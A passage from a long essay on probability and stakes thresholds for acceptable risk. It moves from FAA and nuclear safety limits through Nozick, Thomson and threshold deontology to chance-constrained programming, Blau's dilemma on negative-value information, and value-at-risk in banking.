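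Part of the reason is that somebody would have to divide the total. In its report, the FAA asks whether an annual risk budget should go to the first applicants, be split equally among that year's applicants, or work as a rolling average. It also asks whether a satellite should count in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which may be hard to predict. The FAA also could not enforce a total alone, because it has no authority over foreign companies' satellites launched from other countries.

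In July 2026, the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules and asked for comments on further changes (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026). The FCC described the new system as a "licensing assembly line" that would process applications faster. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, a paper on orbital collisions from the same month, found that the debris plans that national regulators require still rarely address aggregate risks.

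In October, Head (2026) reported in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* that the agency had eliminated a cumulative, rolling limit meant to reduce this risk, as launches became more frequent. In November, the FAA proposed changing how launch companies show that they protect the public against accidents with multiple casualties. The deadline for comments is December 9 (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026).

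### Objections to the numbers

Philosophers have objected to any cut-off, but most critics of the engineers' figures have had more practical complaints, such as false precision. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. An error of that size can easily change whether a plant meets a limit.

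Nobody can check the smallest limits directly, because an airline would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that it occurs less than once per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that much. Engineers have to calculate the figure by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, and the result can be far too low if one cause, such as a fire or a maintenance error, produces several failures together. The FAA requires a search for such causes and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof. Risk estimates for re-entering satellites also depend on the model. In a study of uncontrolled re-entries from 2010 to 2024, Pardini and Anselmo (2026) used four different formulas just to convert an object's mass into the area its debris endangers.

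An average can also conceal an uneven distribution of risk. The NRC's accident goal limits the risk to the average person near a plant, so some residents may face more. Debris from orbit falls mainly on the latitudes that satellites pass over most, and many of the people there had no part in the launch. Byers and Wright (2022), in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, found that the major spacefaring countries impose a disproportionate share of the casualty risk from rocket bodies on the Global South. Launch companies could steer most rockets into the ocean, but they would have to pay for extra fuel.

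The last complaint is that regulators pick numbers that industry can already meet. This is partly true of the aircraft limit, which started from the accident rate of the 1960s and which the FAA keeps because the safety it has produced in service "continues to be acceptable". HSE acknowledges that its upper levels rarely make a difference, because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. The duty to keep reducing risk constrains these industries far more than the threshold does. The NRC's 0.1% is a partial counterexample, because it was stricter than many in the industry wanted. Regulators also don't always enforce limits that would require industry to change. Byers and Wright report that governments often ignore or waive the 1-in-10,000 limit for rocket bodies when meeting it would cost too much.

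## Thresholds on stakes and thresholds on probability, 1974 to 2000

Regulators can take a limit from accident statistics and revise it after a public inquiry, but a limit in a rights-based moral theory has to come from the rights themselves, and it is hard to derive one. The best-known statement of this difficulty is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy defending a minimal state. Nozick treats rights as "side constraints", meaning that people may pursue any goal as long as they violate nobody's rights in doing so. He noticed that this resembles a constrained optimization problem. In a footnote, he refers to a textbook on nonlinear programming that replaces constraints with penalties, and he considers giving one's own violations an infinite negative weight, though he thought such devices "gimmicky".

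### Acts that only risk a violation

Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it violates no right. One answer is a single cut-off probability for all harms. Another is a cut-off that falls as the harm gets worse, so that an act violates a person's rights if

p × H ≥ v,

where p is the probability that the act harms that person, H is the size of the harm, and v is a fixed value that is the same for all acts. Suppose death counts as a loss of £2 million, as in British safety appraisals, and v is £2,000. A 1-in-1,000 chance of death then violates a right, and so does a 1-in-10 chance of losing £20,000.

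But someone who stole £1,999 would violate no right. In the natural-rights tradition Nozick worked in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so v can't be more than a penny. A 1-in-200-million chance of death would then be too much. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, one in a million a year, is 200 times as high.

Nozick suspected that asking where to draw the line on probability was part of the problem, because probabilities vary continuously and any line other than 0 or 1 looks arbitrary. A better theory might start from some other feature of risky acts, even if it forbade one act and allowed another with a higher expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

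Without a threshold for acceptable risk, he compared three ways to treat a risky act. A community could prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. It could permit the act if the agent compensates the people actually harmed. Or it could require the agent to compensate everyone exposed to the risk.

Prohibition makes most sense for acts that people would fear even if they expected compensation. Many risks are too small to frighten anyone individually, but a large number of them together would. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, and choosing which to allow requires a central authority, which a stateless society lacks. A ban also burdens people who would never have hurt anyone, such as an epileptic who could have driven all his life without an accident. Nozick therefore proposed that those who gain security from such a ban must compensate the people it restricts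 for the disadvantage it causes them, which might include the cost of taxis. They would owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because doing that is not an ordinary and important part of people's lives.

Paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairest, but measuring all the risks and collecting the payments would be enormously expensive. Paying only the victims is cheaper, but nobody can compensate the dead. Nozick suggested that people could sell in advance the right to any payment due on their death. A right with a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying £1 million would sell for at most £100. He also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's argument that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another because each gains the same freedom in return. However, children who die from such risks do not live to receive their share of that freedom.

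The size of a risk also doesn't determine whether to allow it. Nozick pointed out that mining or running trains can endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. A society might still allow the trains and forbid the game because only the trains are valuable enough, but a cut-off on probability alone would have to allow both or forbid both.

### Is there a right against risk?

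McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought that Nozick's argument could be answered but that a different one defeated the rights view. The view tests an act against each individual's claims, so it can miss a danger that is spread across many people. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives figures for a later version of McKerlie's example. A man can dump toxic waste into a pond he shares with one neighbor, who then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, or into a river, where a million people each have a 1-in-1-million chance. If the cut-off lies between these two probabilities, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

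In the original example, the waste threatens several farms. McKerlie noted that if the farmers transferred their land to a single corporation, its rights would forbid the dumping, though he found the dumping objectionable even if the farmers kept their land. He also mentioned David Lewis's example of a person who aims a series of small risks at one victim, each below the limit. Other philosophers later developed objections of this kind.

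Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, argued that we have a right that others not harm us, even by accident, but did not rely on any right against risk. In one of her cases, a man clearing his land throws a log into the highway, and a passing neighbor sees it in time. If every risk violated a right, the man might also have wronged someone in Hong Kong, who could have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. If only high risks violated a right, Thomson would have had to say how high the risk must be and what it must be a risk of. The neighbor might have had a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability one could compare with a limit. The FAA deals with a similar problem by setting separate limits for minor, major and catastrophic failures, but this requires a number for each level of harm.

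Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. Thomson explained this without appealing to a right against risk. On her account, the player imposes a high risk of death, and nothing in the circumstances justifies it. But Martin Smith shows that the high risk cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the player first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below a cut-off of, say, 1 in 500,000. Playing this game for fun still seems very different from making toast, which also carries a tiny risk of killing a neighbor in a fire.

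Another view, which Martin Smith attributes to McCarthy, is that every risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. On this view, the river case involves a million infringements and the pond case only one, so the river case is worse. But making toast also infringes the neighbors' rights, and critics complain that a right is worth little if a wish for toast can outweigh it.

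### Prohibitions that give way

Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether one may violate rights to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists answer that one may, if enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) takes its account of the view from a 1989 article on torture by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On that account, violating rights may even be required once the threshold is reached.

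*Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017), which defends threshold deontology under its other common name, describes Moore's comparison of a moral prohibition to a dam. Bad consequences rise behind the prohibition like water and have no effect until they spill over the top. Moore set the threshold for torture so high that he thought almost no decision a real interrogator faces, and perhaps none, would reach it. Below that threshold, he held, the ban is absolute. Thomas Nagel's example of a threshold for killing is lower, at 50 deaths prevented.

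Shelly Kagan counts people as deontologists if they combine such prohibitions with a concern for consequences. Saul Smilansky objects that someone who lets consequences override a prohibition beyond a certain point is a pluralist, with two kinds of moral concern. Cook agrees with Kagan, but only if the threshold is high, because a rule that trivial benefits could override would hardly be a prohibition.

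Deontologists also have to decide how to add up the benefits. They don't think one may kill a person to spare billions of people a minor headache. Thomson therefore proposed that one may infringe a right only if the gain to at least one beneficiary would justify it alone. Saving one person's life justifies causing someone else a little pain but not killing them, so on this proposal saving a billion lives doesn't justify killing someone either. She accepted that result but didn't rest her later arguments on it, since she knew many readers would think large numbers matter.

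### Alexander's hostages

According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander's basic complaint is that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. Cook would set each threshold by averaging a community's considered judgments and accept that it may differ between cultures. Alexander has said that even if almost everyone settled on 56 lives as the threshold, he would want a deeper explanation. Limits on probability face a similar objection.

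His other objections concern what happens near the line. Suppose it takes 100 lives to justify torturing an innocent person. The police must then let 99 hostages die, but may torture to save 100. Any rule that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden has a line like this, including a rule that gives torture a finite penalty. But if the penalty equals 100 lives, the choice near the line is almost a tie, since torture is one life worse than refraining at 99 hostages and equal to it at 100. A deontologist thinks torture at 99 is a grave wrong, and it is hard to see how one more hostage could remove that wrong. Cook softens the change by adding a zone between forbidden and required, where people's intuitions are unclear and either choice is permissible, but what is permitted or required still changes at the edges of that zone.

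In the first of three cases that Cook quotes from Alexander, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one life. Cook replies that they should continue, because the torture as a whole will save 100. He adds that if the terrorist revealed the locations of only 50 hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. The police can't know when they begin how many he will reveal, so they can't apply Cook's reply without a further rule about how likely success must be.

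In the second case, there are 99 hostages, and a man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the blast, though he may be injured. The police lure him closer. With 100 lives now at stake, they torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone is saved, including the man, who has escaped a likely injury. Putting him in mortal danger therefore seems to have benefited him. Cook answers that luring him was a separate violation, which used him as a means to make the torture permissible, and that 100 lives are enough to justify only the torture. This is a good reply when the police lure the man, but it doesn't help if he wanders into range by accident, because his arrival still makes the torture permissible and leaves him better off.

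In the third case, the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister to save 100 people, because they are unsure that torturing one will be enough. The threshold permits only one torture, so Alexander asks whose rights the police violated. Cook says that the wrong is impersonal and belongs to neither sibling. Some deontologists can give that answer, but it is harder for those who, like Nozick and Thomson, base the prohibition on the rights of the person harmed.

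### The two thresholds on one graph

A graph can show an act's benefit, in lives saved, on the horizontal axis and its violation probability, from 0 to 100%, on the vertical axis. A probability threshold of 1% is then a horizontal line near the bottom. It permits every act below the line and forbids every act above it, however many lives the act would save.

A stakes threshold of 1,000 lives is a vertical line on the graph. It permits everything to its right, including certain killing at the top edge. It forbids certain killing to its left but doesn't determine which risks of killing are forbidden there. A deontologist who allows no risk on that side permits only the bottom edge, where the probability is zero.

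If the probability limit rises with the stakes, the boundary slopes upward and the rule permits acts that fall below it. The simplest version is a finite penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 lives, for example, the limit rises by 0.1 percentage points for each life saved. A deontologist who wants to keep an absolute ban on acts that are certain to kill could let the boundary level off, for example at 10%.

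Two cases from opposite corners of the graph show how much the rules differ. In one, an act is certain to kill someone but saves a million people. In the other, an act has a 0.1% risk of killing someone and saves an afternoon's work. If the afternoon is worth £200 and a life £2 million, the benefit is one ten-thousandth of a life, and the simplest sloping limit allows a risk of only 1 in 10 million.

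| Rule | Certain killing, saves a million | 0.1% risk, saves an afternoon's work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold of 1% | forbids | permits |
| Stakes threshold of 1,000 lives, with no risk allowed below it | permits | forbids |
| Stakes threshold of 1,000 lives, with only certain killing forbidden below it | permits | permits |
| Limit that rises to 100% at 1,000 lives | permits | forbids |
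| Limit that rises and levels off at 10% | forbids | forbids |

The first two rules disagree about both cases, so neither kind of threshold implies the other. The probability threshold does badly in the second case, which even an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject because the expected loss is £2,000 and the gain is only £200. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would fix this, but it would also forbid a 0.1% risk taken to save 100 people.

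A deontologist can hold both thresholds and permit an act if its risk is at most 1% or if it saves at least 1,000 people. The permitted region is then the strip along the bottom plus everything to the right of the vertical line. Going from 999 lives saved to 1,000 raises the highest permitted risk from 1% to 100%, so Alexander's sudden change returns.

A sloping limit has no such jump, and it fits some common judgments better. In an example from *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017), a driver can reach a town quickly by crossing farmland where he might run over children he can't see. He may not cross to sell his wheat, but he may, and perhaps must, cross to bring food to a famine if the children are almost certainly elsewhere. Raising the chance that children are there eventually makes the crossing wrong, and raising the chance that the food will otherwise come too late can make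 it right again. Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities can matter in this way but denies that deontologists must therefore multiply them by values, so the example supports a limit that rises, but not any particular slope.

### Why a stakes threshold still needs a rule for risk

A stakes threshold lifts the prohibition only in extreme cases, so it leaves the absolutist's problem about risk unsolved in all the others. If Moore is right that almost every real decision falls below the threshold, a moderate deontologist still has to choose among the absolutist's three answers almost every time.

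The good a violation would achieve is usually uncertain too. Thomson thinks a good chance of saving someone's life can justify a minor infringement even if the person dies anyway, and she measures such a chance by multiplying the increase in probability by the size of the good. If one also adds these products across people, a 1% chance of saving 100,000 people counts as 1,000 lives and just reaches a threshold of 1,000. Nagel would still keep to the prohibition, because he requires the case for breaking it to be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

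## Whether a probability limit hides a price, 1974 to 1987

Nozick's footnote on nonlinear programming refers to a standard technique that replaces a constraint with a penalty leading to the same choice. If this always worked for a limit on violation probability, the limit would amount to a finite penalty, and a deontologist who adopted it to avoid putting a price on killing would have set one anyway. From 1974 to 1987, operations researchers argued over the closely related problem of how to value information for someone who plans under a chance constraint.

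### The price implied by a limit

An agent who wants the greatest benefit B(a) among acts with P(violation | a) ≤ t can combine the goal and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(a, λ) = B(a) − λ × [P(violation | a) − t].

The multiplier λ is zero or a positive number. Since λ × t is the same for every act, the act that maximizes L also maximizes

B(a) − λ × P(violation | a),

which is the finite-penalty formula with λ in place of K.

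Suppose that for some λ, the act with the highest score has a risk of exactly t. Every other permitted act has at most this much risk, so its penalty is no larger. If one of them had a greater benefit, it would also have a higher score, which contradicts the assumption. The highest-scoring act is therefore also the best one under the limit, and an observer could not tell from this choice which of the two rules the agent follows.

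Suppose the driver with the antidote can choose her speed, and a trip with an r% risk of killing a pedestrian saves an average of 10√r people. She saves 5 people at a risk of 0.25%, 10 at 1% and 20 at 4%. Raising her limit from 1% to 1.1% would let her save about half a person more. This rate of exchange is the limit's shadow price, the extra benefit at the optimum per unit by which the constraint is relaxed. Half a person per 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to 500 people per certain killing. A driver with no limit but a fixed penalty of 500 lives for killing a pedestrian would therefore choose the same speed. Her expected score, lives saved minus the penalty times the risk, is 5 at a 1% risk (10 − 5), 3.75 at 0.25% and 0 at 4%.

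Now suppose that 1,000 times as many people need the antidote. Under the limit, the driver keeps to the same speed and saves 10,000. The shadow price rises to 500,000 lives per killing, because the extra risk that would have saved half a life would now save 500. With a fixed penalty of 500, she would keep increasing her speed, because even a certain killing would count as only 500 lives lost against 100,000 saved. The limit therefore corresponds to a penalty that rises in proportion to the stakes. An absolutist may find this attractive, because no emergency is big enough to justify a higher risk.

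An economist would object that the limit wastes lives. Suppose the driver makes both trips. Reducing the risk on the smaller trip from 1% to 0.9% would lose about half a life, while raising it on the larger trip from 1% to 1.1% would save almost 500. The total risk of killing would barely change. The absolutist can answer that the two trips endanger different pedestrians, and that the limit exists to prevent this kind of exchange.

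The shadow price can also be zero. If the driver's best speed had a risk of only 0.6%, raising the limit would gain her nothing. A shadow price of zero corresponds formally to the earlier complaint that a threshold treats all risks below it alike.

### When no penalty gives the same choice

The equivalence requires a suitable λ, which doesn't always exist. Suppose an agent has three options and a limit of 1%. Option A has no benefit and no risk, B has a benefit of 3 and a risk of 0.8%, and C has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2%. The limit rules out C, so the agent chooses B.

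For a penalty K to give the same result, B has to beat A, which requires

3 − 0.008K > 0, so K < 375.

It also has to beat C, which requires

3 − 0.008K > 10 − 0.02K, so K > 583.

No number is both below 375 and above 583. The scores at three penalties show what happens instead.

| Penalty | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 500 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 600 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 |

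As the penalty rises past 500, the agent switches from the riskiest option to the safest and never chooses B. On a graph of benefit against risk, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through a benefit of 4 at a risk of 0.8%. With a fixed penalty, the agent can choose only options on the upper edge of the region that such lines enclose. The Lagrangian method gives 5 as the lowest upper bound on the benefit, but the best permitted option gives only 3. Mathematicians call this difference of 2 a duality gap.

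Gaps of this kind are common in moral choices, which often offer only a few separate options. They also occur when a quantity can vary smoothly, like the stock at the heating-oil depot. Suppose storage costs $10 a barrel and the supplier pays a fixed penalty for any winter with a shortage. If the penalty is low, the cheapest plan is to store nothing and pay every year. At a penalty of about $1.2 million, the cheapest plan jumps to about 117,800 barrels, which leaves a chance of shortage just under 4%. No size of penalty would make the supplier choose the 116,450 barrels that a 5% limit requires.

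### Choosing by lottery

The gap between A, B and C disappears if the agent may choose at random. Tossing a coin between A and C gives an average benefit of 5 and a risk of

½ × 0% + ½ × 2% = 1%,

which is within the limit and better than B. The limit again has a shadow price, which is 500. If it rose to 1.1%, the agent could choose C with a probability of 55% and get an average benefit of 5.5. A penalty of 500 still gives no reason to toss the coin, though, because at that price A, C and every lottery between them have the same score.

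Charnes and colleagues saw no mathematical difficulty in such lotteries. A planner can treat the result of the toss as another random quantity, like the weather, that becomes known before the decision. It is less clear whether a person may use a lottery to reach a forbidden act. If the coin comes up for C, the agent has to do something they know carries a 2% risk. Someone who believes that the threshold applies to each act when it is done cannot then do C, so the lottery was never available to them.

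The lottery seems acceptable from the pedestrians' point of view. Before the toss they face a total risk of 1%, the same as from an ordinary act at the limit, and it is hard to see why they should care whether part of the uncertainty comes from a coin. But the same argument would permit killings that a deontologist would reject. An agent who could save a million people by certainly killing one could draw from a box of 100 tickets, one of them marked, and kill only if the marked ticket comes up. The probability of a violation before the draw is 1%, so if lotteries are allowed, a 1% threshold permits deliberate, certain killing as long as the agent first holds a draw with a 99% chance of preventing it. Martin Smith's revolver picked from 100,000 raises a similar doubt, since the player lowers the risk only by adding empty guns, which doesn't seem to make the game more acceptable.

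Suppose that a machine tosses the coin and carries out A or C without showing the result. The agent who presses the button takes a 1% risk and has an expected benefit of 5. If the machine instead shows the result and waits for confirmation, an agent who applies the limit to each act must refuse C, and does best to choose B for a benefit of 3. The agent is therefore better off without the display, even though it is free and accurate.

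### Blau's dilemma

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) found that information can have a negative value in the basic form of chance-constrained programming. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. Free information normally has a value of zero or more, because the agent can ignore it, and perfect information is worth at least as much as a sample. In Blau's example, both values were negative, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample.

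Suppose the driver's trip would save 10 people. One day in ten, a procession crosses the route and her risk of killing someone is 8%; on other days there is no risk. If she doesn't know which kind of day it is, her risk is 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit, so she may go. A free phone call would tell her whether there is a procession. If she calls, she has to stay at home one day in ten, and the average number of people saved falls from 10 to 9. In terms of the benefit she is trying to maximize, the call has a value of −1, and she would accept saving almost one fewer person on average to avoid making it. The call would also remove the entire risk to pedestrians, but under the limit, reducing a risk that is already below 1% doesn't count as a benefit.

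Blau's odd ranking of perfect information also appears with a different source of information, a detector that recognizes in advance which trips would kill someone. A detector that caught half of these trips would stop 0.4% of all trips, leave the remaining risk within the limit, and reduce the average number of lives saved by 0.04. A perfect detector would stop 0.8% of all trips and reduce the average by 0.08, so it would be worth less than the imperfect one.

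Under a fixed penalty of 500 lives, the driver welcomes the call. The trip scores 10 − 4 = 6 without the call and 9 with it, because she then saves an average of 9 people at no risk. The call is therefore worth 3, and its value is never negative under a fixed penalty.

Information can also help under a chance constraint. With a perfect forecast of winter demand, the heating-oil supplier could store exactly what each winter needs, which averages 100,000 barrels instead of 116,450. It would have to cover even the coldest winters, which the 5% limit lets it neglect without a forecast, but the savings in mild winters would outweigh the extra oil. The driver would gain nothing comparable, because she would have set off anyway.

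Blau's problem has a modern version in the maintenance of bridges and buildings. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, consider an owner who must repair a structure if its probability of failure is above 10%. A failure would cost the owner three times as much as a repair, so without the rule it would be worth repairing only above a probability of one in three. Just below 10%, the owner expects to lose 0.3 times the repair cost by doing nothing. Just above it, the owner has to pay the full cost. An inspection that would move the probability only slightly, and is equally likely to move it up or down, therefore has an expected cost of

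½ × (1 − 0.3) = 35% of a repair.

The owner would pay up to that amount to prevent an almost worthless inspection. An owner just above 10% would pay the same amount for one, in the hope of escaping the rule. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to owners who inspect and repair repeatedly.

Pozzi and his coauthors also mention an environmental clean-up project whose managers took few field samples, to lower the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can encourage similar behaviour by punishing recklessness, which involves knowing about a risk, more heavily than negligence.

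Their remedy is a price. If society counts a failure as ten times as costly as a repair, it can charge the owner for the part of the failure's cost that the owner would otherwise ignore. The owner then chooses to repair when the probability of failure is above 10%, and values inspections as society does. A charge proportional to the probability of failure works equally well.

Combining a threshold with a finite penalty, as the British safety regulator does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the driver also counts each killing as K lives, the phone call is worth 0.008K − 1, which is negative only if K is below 125. At those penalties, she would have driven through the procession without the limit, so she avoids information only where the limit is stricter than her own weighing of harms and benefits.

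### Judging the whole plan in advance

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) responded that Blau had derived his results from what he called a "Basic Chance Constrained Programming Model". Their own method, which they had been developing since the 1950s, was broader. It lets the planner choose a whole decision rule in advance and apply the probability limit to that rule.

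The 1972 review by Charnes and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of limit on the chance of failure. A total probability constraint limits the chance averaged over everything the planner might observe. A conditional probability constraint limits the chance given what the planner has observed. The driver avoids the phone call only under a conditional constraint. Under a total one, she may adopt the rule "go whatever the call tells me", which has a risk of 0.8%. Every plan available without the call is still open to her, so the call can't make her worse off.

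This solves the mathematical problem but has a serious moral drawback. One day in ten, the driver learns that the risk is 8% and sets off anyway, because her plan as a whole was safe enough. Perfect information makes this more disturbing. Charnes and colleagues describe "clairvoyant" decision rules, which can depend on every random quantity in the problem and help to measure the value of information. A clairvoyant driver under a total limit of 1% could know for certain that today's trip will kill a pedestrian and still be allowed to make it, because such trips are only 0.8% of the total. Few deontologists could accept this, since most think that what an agent may do depends on what she knows when she acts.

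Operations researchers were more concerned with whether chance constraints make economic sense. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared them with models that include the cost of correcting a plan after the event. They argued that two models can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". For example, a penalty of 500 lives and a limit of 1% give the same answer for the driver's first trip, but anyone who relied on that equivalence would get the second trip badly wrong.

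Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that the critics had based a general criticism on a simple, artificial example and had analyzed it incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this a side issue that did not change their conclusions.

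A second exchange dealt with Blau's example directly. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a utility function to derive values for sample information, and these values behaved normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that adding the utility function had created a different problem, so the normal values did not answer Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), reviewed the dispute and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

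LaValle's general point does not depend on that result. If an agent maximizes the expected value of any fixed utility function, free information cannot lower that expected value. A model in which free information does hurt therefore can't be equivalent to one with a fixed utility function, however complicated. Pozzi and his coauthors reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Although a rule against an act in a particular state of the world can be written as an infinite loss in that state, no table of losses can express a rule against an act at a particular level of belief.

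### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests partly on the independence axiom. If someone prefers X to Y, the axiom requires them also to prefer a gamble between X and a third option Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The driver violates this axiom. Let X be staying at home, Y driving with an 8% risk, and Z driving with no risk. Offered only X and Y, she has to choose X. But she prefers a 10% chance of Y and a 90% chance of Z to a 10% chance of X and a 90% chance of Z. The first gamble saves 10 people at a risk of 0.8%, while the second saves an average of 9.

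Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proved that everyone who breaks the axiom will refuse free information in some situation. The proof follows the driver's reasoning about the phone call. She can foresee that she will choose X if she learns there is a procession, so making the call amounts to choosing the gamble with X. She prefers the gamble with Y, which she gets by not calling. She need not approve of her later choice in advance, and may wish she could commit herself to driving regardless, but she has no way to do so.

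Not everyone accepts that this makes her irrational. Maurice Allais, the economist best known for criticizing the axiom, thought that people may care about the whole range of possible outcomes before an event and have no reason to care about it afterwards. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* (1989), David Kelsey describes someone who refuses a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying medical insurance. He sets the case aside because the information takes away an option. A conditional limit also takes away an option, although the driver, unlike the patient, imposes the loss on herself.

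LaValle, writing in the same commentaries, concluded that people who reject independence should judge whole strategies in advance, much as they would under a total probability constraint. He described this as demanding, because they could no longer divide a long plan into stages and solve each separately, and to be sure of today's choice they would have to consider everything they care about in the entire future. He preferred to keep independence. When outcomes have an ethical side, he instead doubted continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome never reverses a preference. A strict absolutist who always minimizes the risk of killing first, and considers other benefits only to break ties, violates continuity but satisfies independence. A probability threshold violates independence but satisfies continuity, except for acts exactly at the limit.

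The driver's rule also violates dominance, which is a weaker axiom than independence. Roughly, dominance means that improving some of a gamble's possible outcomes, and worsening none, can't make the gamble worse. Schlee shows in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that perfect information never has a negative value for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom, even without independence. In 0.8% of cases, the perfect detector replaces a trip that is certain to kill someone with staying at home, which the driver's rule ranks higher, and it changes nothing else. By dominance, the detector can't make her gamble worse, yet she prefers to do without it. Very few critics of expected utility would drop dominance, though many are willing to drop independence.

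### A price that depends on the evidence

In the driver's case, the limit acts like a penalty that changes with her evidence. Before the call, she is below the limit, so the penalty, or shadow price of risk, is zero. If she hears that there is a procession, only a penalty of more than 125 lives would keep her at home. If the penalty were fixed at zero from the start, she would drive whatever she heard, and if it were fixed above 125 lives, she would be glad to know, so she would have no reason to avoid the call in either case. She avoids it because hearing of a procession would raise the penalty.

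"A penalty whose price depends on the situation" therefore fairly describes many single choices, as long as the situation includes what the agent knows. But it doesn't describe how she decides, because she can calculate the price only after finding the best permitted act. For options like A, B and C, there is no price to calculate unless she may use a lottery. The price also doesn't measure how bad she thinks a killing is, since it rose from 500 lives to 500,000 when more people needed the antidote, though nothing about the pedestrian had changed. A deontologist can fairly deny having put a price on killing, but then has to explain why a driver should be allowed to protect her permission to drive by not picking up the phone.

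## Limits on the size of losses in finance, from 1994

A limit on the risk from the driver with the antidote needs only a probability, because she either kills a pedestrian or doesn't, but a bank can lose any amount, so a limit on its losses needs both an amount and a probability. Value-at-risk (VaR) fixes the probability and gives the amount. A trading desk with a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million has at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million by tomorrow.

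Formally, the VaR of an uncertain loss L is the smallest amount v for which

P(L > v) ≤ ε,

where ε is 5% for a 95% VaR. Telling a desk to keep its VaR at or below $10 million therefore imposes a chance constraint, in which "failure" means losing more than $10 million. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that the translation also works in reverse, since every chance constraint is a VaR limit of zero on the amount by which a plan overshoots.

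### How VaR became a standard

The idea is older than chance-constrained programming. According to *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002), A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 judging investments by an upper bound on the probability of a "catastrophic return". American regulators adopted a similar measure in 1980, when interest rates were unusually volatile. They required securities firms to hold enough extra capital to cover, with 95% confidence, their losses over the 30 days it might take to liquidate a troubled firm.

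Firms soon adapted the regulators' calculation for their own use. By the 1980s, a large firm might trade oil, currencies and bonds at separate desks, each with its own measure of risk. The firm couldn't add one desk's sensitivity to the oil price to another's sensitivity to the yen, but VaR expressed both in dollars. Holton reports that by 1993 a fair number of financial firms used VaR to allocate capital or monitor limits.

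In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published its method in a 50-page document, with free data on about 20 markets. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes how the method became the benchmark for measuring financial risk. In April 1995, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading risks. *Landmark development* calls this a dramatic departure from the committee's 1993 proposal.

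Under the resulting rules, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average ten-day 99% VaR. A bank that wanted to take more risk could raise more capital, but for a bank that couldn't do so quickly, the rule worked as a limit on risk. Supervisors checked the models by counting the days on which a bank lost more than its one-day VaR, whether the loss was a dollar over VaR or ten times VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three such days in a trading year of 250 days, and ten or more meant that the model had failed.

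### Losses beyond the limit

Suppose a desk has a 95% VaR limit of $10 million. It can't hold a position with a 6% chance of losing $11 million, but it can hold one with a 4% chance of losing $1 billion, which has a VaR of zero. A trader can create such a position by selling insurance against a rare event. Insuring twice as much doubles the income and the possible loss but leaves the VaR at zero.

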